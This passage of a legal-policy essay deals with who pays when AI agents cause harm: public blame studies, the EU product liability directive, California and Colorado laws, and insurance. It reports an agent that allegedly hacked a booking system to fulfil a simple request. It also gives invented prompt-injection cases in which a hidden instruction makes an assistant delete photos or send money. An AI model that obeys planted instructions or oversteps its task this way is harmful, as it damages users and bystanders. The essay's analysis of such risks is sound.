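The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, in this case that the wording has an effect and that it has none. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for all three parties. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the company's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

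A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply. But the data were 4.8 times as likely if the user's ranking had stayed the same as if it had shifted. For the company's ranking, the figure was 3.3. Views about who is responsible seem harder to change than opinions about whether AI is good or bad.

These results agree with the weak correlation that Nguyen and colleagues found between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it. They conflict with a 2024 study by Joo that Carro and Lagnado cite. In that study, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

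Hou and colleagues tested general descriptions of the technology and did not vary how the harm itself was described. A headline such as "AI agent wipes company's database" attributes the act to the software in the case that readers are judging, and could have a different effect. The researchers also point out that people encounter this language over years rather than in one session, and that a small effect could matter across a large public.

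### Who people think should pay

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), blaming the AI did not reduce the blame placed on its developer. The 1,153 participants read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or told a seriously ill hospital patient to wait, then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved on separate scales from 0 to 6. Both the developer and the user received a lot of blame in every version.

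The "user" in these stories was the firm or hospital that ran the system, usually called the deployer, so the study does not show that people blame ordinary individuals who use AI. Participants did distinguish between the deployer and the developer. The hospital's blame rose most when the patient died, and the developer's rose most when the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision. Explaining the decision made no difference by itself, although some scholars hope that explainable systems will make it easier to hold people responsible.

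Participants who justified their ratings by pointing to the AI's own part in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. They blamed the developer no less, and even slightly more. This appears to contradict the mock-juror results, in which only some of the AI's fault returned to the company. The results probably differ because only the jurors had to assign shares of fault that added up to 100 percent. Lima and colleagues also suggested joint and several liability as a possible starting point for rules that match public opinion, three years before Nguyen and colleagues proposed it.

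Judgements about payment favour the victim more clearly. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima and three co-authors asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in 37 situations. Participants expected developers to pay more, but the amounts varied a lot with how wrong the act seemed and whether it had a victim. A later book chapter, *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), also reports that people expect developers to bear the largest share in most cases.

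The chapter also reports that making AI systems legal persons may conflict with what the public wants. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), an earlier survey of 3,315 Americans, asked whether punishing an AI program or a robot would reform it, deter others or give victims retribution. Legal personhood would let jurors leave fault with the AI, where many of them first put it. But if the AI in the manuscript case kept its 15 percent and owned nothing, the author would lose $15,000 under proportionate liability, much as if that fault had shifted to him.

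Most of these experiments used participants from Prolific, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the general public than if they had sampled different populations. In the driving experiments, the extra blame for humans almost vanished in a representative national sample.

The answers about payment and fault also come from different questions. People who choose an amount for each party can make the developer pay more if they think it should. American jurors usually assign percentages of fault, and the law then determines the payments. A juror who divides fault as P033 did will make the company pay less than a third of the author's loss, even if that juror thinks the company should pay most of it.

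## The EU product liability rules of December 2026 and other ways to share responsibility

From 9 December 2026, a company that sells defective software in the European Union, including AI systems, will have to compensate people for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. If an attacker exploits the defect, the company still owes the full amount, although a court can reduce it if the victim was also at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets these rules and replaces a 1985 product liability law. Each member state has to write the rules into national law, and only three had done so by August 2026.

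### What counts as a product

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. A free assistant counts too if a company offers it as part of its business, but open-source software that people share outside any business does not.

Information is not a product under the rules, so they do not cover the contents of an e-book. A chatbot company will probably argue that a harmful answer is only information. The victim could reply that the complaint is about the software that generated the answer, much as Megan Garcia argued in her suit against Character Technologies.

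A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name, which includes most deployers. If the model inside the product is defective, its developer is liable as well. The victim can collect the full compensation from either company, and the two then settle their shares between themselves.

The rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January, so harm it causes may remain under the older law. But AI companies often change their products, and a product that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new. The change has to alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and create or increase a hazard. Giving a chat assistant the power to make payments might qualify, but improving the emails it writes probably would not.

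### When an AI system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what other products it will connect to, and whether it can learn new behaviour after the sale. They must also consider cybersecurity, and a security flaw can be enough to make a product defective.

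The directive also limits two arguments that companies have used against users. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so advice to monitor an agent for suspicious actions would not protect its maker. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A company in OpenAI's position would struggle to argue that a teenager's conversations about suicide were outside foreseeable use. It also could not rely on its terms of use, because a contract cannot limit or exclude liability under the directive.

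Manufacturers keep some defences. For example, a company does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence will not help with ordinary prompt injection, even if nobody can completely fix it, because specialists have known about it since 2022.

The lack of a complete fix still matters because the public cannot reasonably expect perfection. A company could argue that an agent that resists 99.8 percent of attacks is as safe as anyone should expect. A victim would have a stronger argument by criticising the safeguards around the model, as Cowork's users could have done in January. Releasing a safer version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a victim could not win just by pointing to the checkpoint that Anthropic added afterwards.

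### Help with evidence

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is hard when the company holds the logs and test results. A victim who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. In a case like Cowork's, that could include an outside researcher's earlier report of the same flaw. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

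The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the law requires a log, a missing one can be such a breach. How much the presumption about safety rules helps depends on which rules are in force. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU has cut back its AI Act, the main law on AI safety, and delayed a core part of it.

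If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its causal role, once the victim shows that it is likely. Lawmakers wrote this rule with AI in mind, and the victim does not have to explain how the system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also ask for the victim's evidence, such as a record of which approval settings the victim chose.

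### A family's deleted photos

Suppose Eszter, who lives in Budapest, buys an AI assistant launched in 2027 and asks it to sort a folder of family photos and school documents. One document, which she downloaded from a parents' forum, contains a hidden instruction to delete everything in the folder, and the assistant follows it. Eszter has no backup and pays a specialist €2,000 to recover the photos.

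The directive covers destroyed data that the victim does not use for professional purposes, including the cost of recovering it. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability") that the old law's €500 deduction for property damage also disappears. The assistant was probably defective, because people can reasonably expect it not to erase their files because of a stranger's document. The company could have moved deleted files to a recycle bin or required approval for permanent deletion.

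Under Article 13, a company's liability does not fall because a third party, such as Eszter's attacker, also contributed to the damage. The lawmakers gave the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. Liability can fall, even to nothing, if a victim such as Eszter was partly at fault. Their example is a person who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

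If a court considered the attacker 60 percent responsible, the company 25 percent and Eszter 15 percent, the company would owe her €500 under the proportionate rule that Florida applied to Tesla. Under Article 13, the company cannot deduct the attacker's share, so Eszter would receive €1,700 if the court deducted only her 15 percent. The company may try to recover money from the attacker if he is found.

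The attacker's role can still matter when the court decides whether the assistant was defective. If the attacker used a method that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped, the court may find no defect, and then the company owes nothing. Companies will therefore probably concentrate on whether there was a defect.

Only the fault of the victim, or of "any person for whom the injured person is responsible", can reduce compensation. A court might count a young child who approved the deletion as such a person, but it should not count the assistant, because software is not a person. If Eszter's husband had been the user and had switched off the safeguards, his carelessness would not normally reduce her compensation for her own photos. If the Key Largo crash had fallen under these rules and the court had found the Tesla defective, George McGee's 67 percent share of the fault would not have reduced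 the compensation that Tesla owed the bystanders.

Eszter might get very little if nobody could recover the photos. Family pictures have no market price, and national law determines whether she can claim for distress. If she could download copies from cloud storage for free, she would normally have no loss to claim. If she also used the pictures in her work as a photographer, the directive would not cover them, even if she used them mainly at home.

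### Why stolen money falls outside

If the hidden instruction had instead made the assistant transfer $1,000 from Eszter's bank account to the attacker, she would have lost money without any injury, property damage or destruction of data. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the lawmakers excluded it from the new rules. She could argue that the transfer corrupted her bank's data, but the bank's records would be accurate because the money had left her account.

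Financial losses count only when they result from a kind of harm that the directive covers. The €2,000 for data recovery qualifies because it results from the deletion, but the stolen $1,000 does not result from any covered harm. Eszter could therefore receive compensation under the directive for the deletion but not for the theft, even if the same weakness in the assistant led to both.

| Harm from a defective AI product | Covered by the directive? |
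|---|---|
| Deleted private photos | Yes, including recovery costs |
| Deleted work files | No |
| Damage to a laptop used at home and for work | Yes |
| A private file copied to a thief | No, though data protection law may help |
| $1,000 sent to a thief | No |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |

The usual reasons for limiting claims over pure economic loss are that one mistake can cost a huge number of people money and that they can often protect themselves by contract. This reasoning makes sense for two companies that negotiate their terms, but it is less persuasive for a consumer, who has to accept the terms or do without the product.

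Victims keep any claim they have under contract, payment or negligence law, though banks may resist. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) ("AI agents") reports that JPMorgan Chase announced on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login would bear the losses. For personal accounts in the United States, that announcement cannot settle the disputed question of whether such a customer has "furnished" the login under Regulation E.

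### Which countries are ready

By August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. More countries have probably finished since then, because several parliaments planned votes in the autumn.

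Austria looks likely to be late. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the public consultation on its draft had ended on 12 November, but that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not allow them to treat software as a product.

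Compensation will also vary between countries that transpose the directive on time. Finland will hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have proposed tests for excessive difficulty of proof that are easier to meet than the directive's, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether those tests are allowed.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive could have helped some victims whose losses fall outside product liability, including people who lost money. In the October interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) asked Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist in the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left.

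Stanciuc describes a debate in the Parliament the same month, in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and their fines do not compensate the people harmed.

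### California and Colorado

American states have made narrower changes. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for California's senators, found no example of that defence succeeding. It cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an attempt to use it. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court. Opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version of the bill lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

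The word "used" means that AB 316 also applies to people like Ruth. If Paul sued her in California, she could not defend herself by saying that her assistant acted autonomously. She could still argue that she did not foresee the transfer and that the attacker and the deployer were more at fault.

The law may make little difference after a prompt injection, because the company would blame the attacker's instructions rather than argue that the AI acted on its own. Unlike a European manufacturer, the company could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the attacker. But in California, this would usually reduce only the damages it owed for non-financial harm.

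AB 316 also leaves jurors to decide where to assign the fault they would otherwise have put on the AI. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, participants shifted some of that fault to the victim or the user.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that influence important decisions about a person. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer.

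For example, if a landlord rejects a tenant on the advice of a screening program that discriminates by race, and a court awards $50,000, a developer who is 60 percent at fault owes $30,000 and a landlord who is 40 percent at fault owes $20,000. The act does not make either of them liable for the other's share, though existing law might. It also gives defendants no new way to assign fault to the tenant. Contracts that would make one company pay for the other's own discrimination are void.

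A developer is liable only if the landlord used the program in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. The European test is stricter on developers because it also covers unintended uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. But a developer cannot rely only on the restrictions in its manual, because its advertising counts too. If a similar rule applied to Cowork, Anthropic's advice to keep financial documents away from the agent would not outweigh its promotion of the agent for building spreadsheets from users' files.

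Colorado's rule would not help Ruth, Paul or Eszter, because none of them is suing over discrimination.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists often argue that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents, drawing on Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law. If several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that lets one of them escape all liability gives that party too little reason to take care.

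In an invented example, an assistant has 100,000 users, and each year attackers use it to steal $1,000 from one user in a thousand, for a total loss of $100,000. The company could block payments to new recipients unless the user confirms them, which would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 90 percent of the thefts, saving users $90,000. Alternatively, every user could spend ten minutes a month reading the assistant's logs. If their time is worth $15 an hour, this would cost $3 million a year, thirty times the most it could save.

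In this example, the company can clearly prevent the loss more easily than the user can, but users can take some simple precautions. Moving life savings to an account that the assistant cannot reach takes a few minutes. The principle therefore supports putting most of the loss on the company, and perhaps some of it on a user who gave the assistant access to everything despite a clear warning.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility for agents that act in users' accounts. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised and for missing logs. The website or service that hosts the account would be responsible for negligent security. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, unlawful uses and "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". Under this scheme, Ruth would not be responsible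 for an instruction that was hidden from her.

In practice, the law often puts the risk on someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The principle is also hard to apply when outsiders cannot tell what each precaution would have cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks, which makes it hard to trace harm to a particular design choice.

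### Strict liability or negligence

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In the example with 100,000 users, ten thefts a year remain after the company adds its confirmation rule. If a court considers that rule sufficient care, the ten victims lose $1,000 each under negligence law. Under strict liability, the company pays them a total of $10,000 a year, or 10 cents per user.

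Either rule can give the company a reason to spend $20,000 to avoid $90,000 in claims. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for precautions that a court would not know about, and to consider whether the product is worth offering at all. Under strict liability, victims do not have to find out what happened inside the company. But a company could have to pay for harm it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, which might discourage useful products.

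The European rules fall between these two positions. The victim has to show a defect but does not have to prove carelessness. In a design case, a court deciding how much safety the public may expect will probably consider many of the same facts as in a negligence case.

American courts are unlikely to go further without new legislation. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Calo thinks negligence law can still improve safety, as it has in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, argues that courts can often infer fault from the event, without examining the software. For example, it may be enough that a self-driving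 car ran a red light.

Negligence is an awkward test for users too. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Few people would expect such a harmless request to lead to hacking.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that it is hard to hold users liable for harm their AI agents cause. Negligence depends on foreseeability, and a user may not foresee the hundreds of decisions an agent may make after one request. That protection could weaken as people learn what agents do. A user who makes the same request after years of news about agents breaking into websites will find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

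*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests judging a user's fault against what people knew, or could have known, about the particular system. A user who exploits a known dangerous tendency could be negligent. If a user deliberately gets around strong safeguards, the developer may escape liability, though not always. This is fairer than assuming everyone knows AI is risky. But most of the relevant knowledge is in the company's test results and incident reports, so ordinary users should be responsible only for risks the company has explained to them.

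### "Shared responsibility"

AI companies often describe security as a shared responsibility, an idea borrowed from cloud computing. A cloud provider usually secures its buildings, machines and network, and the customer secures what it runs on them, for example by controlling who can log in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, extends the idea to AI agents. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* assigns responsibilities to model developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside websites and users.

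The Forum argues that a failure can do more damage the more permissions a user has granted. It uses the idea some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", that an agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. An email assistant normally has all three abilities. Removing one, for instance by allowing messages only to approved recipients, would have protected Ruth's files.

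Users can sometimes limit what an AI system can do by disconnecting a folder or an account. But the deployer decides whether an option such as a list of approved recipients exists and whether it is on by default. The Forum accepts that guidance should match what each party directly controls. It also concedes that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through them.

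The comparison with cloud computing does not fit consumers well. A business that rents cloud servers typically employs people who understand the settings, and the provider can tell the business in advance exactly which parts it has to secure. A prompt injection attack crosses the line between the customer's part and the provider's, because the user chooses the folder the model reads, a stranger supplies the text, and the company's model wrongly treats the text as an instruction.

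The model also helps identify who should take precautions, which is a separate question from who should pay. A user may have a duty to choose permissions sensibly and still deserve compensation when an unrelated safeguard fails. Anthropic's statement that users remain responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf goes well beyond asking them to take their own precautions.

### Insurance

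Strict liability is easier for companies to bear if they can insure against it. In the example above, an insurer could cover the ten remaining thefts for a little more than 10 cents per user. Users would find it hard to buy their own insurance against hijacked assistants, and would not know what it should cost. Insurers could also charge less to companies that limit what their agents can do.

Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the directive's new risks, including lost data and psychological harm. Insurers may exclude harm from AI or charge small firms more than they can afford. This could affect people like Januschewsky, who works in communications, built his first app for other people with an AI coding agent, and expected to start testing it in December. He believes the product liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small software businesses. The directive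 lets a small software maker agree with a larger company that the larger one will not reclaim compensation from it, but this does not help someone who sells directly to the public.

Insurance does not help victims when the liable company is bankrupt and uninsured. The directive allows member states to compensate these victims through special funds, preferably without public money. The British refund scheme already spreads fraud losses similarly, since banks pay most of them and all their customers indirectly share the cost.

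### What users should answer for

The best reason to leave some responsibility with users is that they control things nobody else does. Only Eszter knows which of her photos are irreplaceable, and only Ruth knows whether she needs to give her assistant the client folder, so a company cannot choose sensible limits for every household. But control is a reason to blame users only if they understand the choice. Someone who picks a folder without knowing that the assistant could follow instructions in one of its documents has less control than it seems.

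A second argument is moral hazard, the concern that people will be less careful if they expect compensation. Critics also raised it against the British refund scheme. European lawmakers responded by letting courts reduce compensation when the victim was careless, but not for every mistake the company could have foreseen. Eszter also has enough reason to be careful, because she would rather keep her photos than receive €2,000.

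Users also benefit from powerful tools. If companies had to pay for everything an agent did, they might block payments to new recipients, require approval for every email, or withdraw the product from some countries. The Frontier Model Forum points out that tight permissions hinder recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, and that some users are more skilled and more willing to take risks than others.

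A company could deal with this by keeping the strict limits on by default and letting experienced users switch them off after a specific warning. Users who did so would bear more of their own losses. In Europe, the company could not shift those losses to users by contract, but it could argue in court that the user was at fault.

Accepting a risk in this way can bind only the person who accepts it. If Ruth switched off the limits to save time, that would be a good reason to reduce her own compensation, but Paul never agreed to anything. He should be able to claim from the company that offered the setting, and perhaps from Ruth as well.
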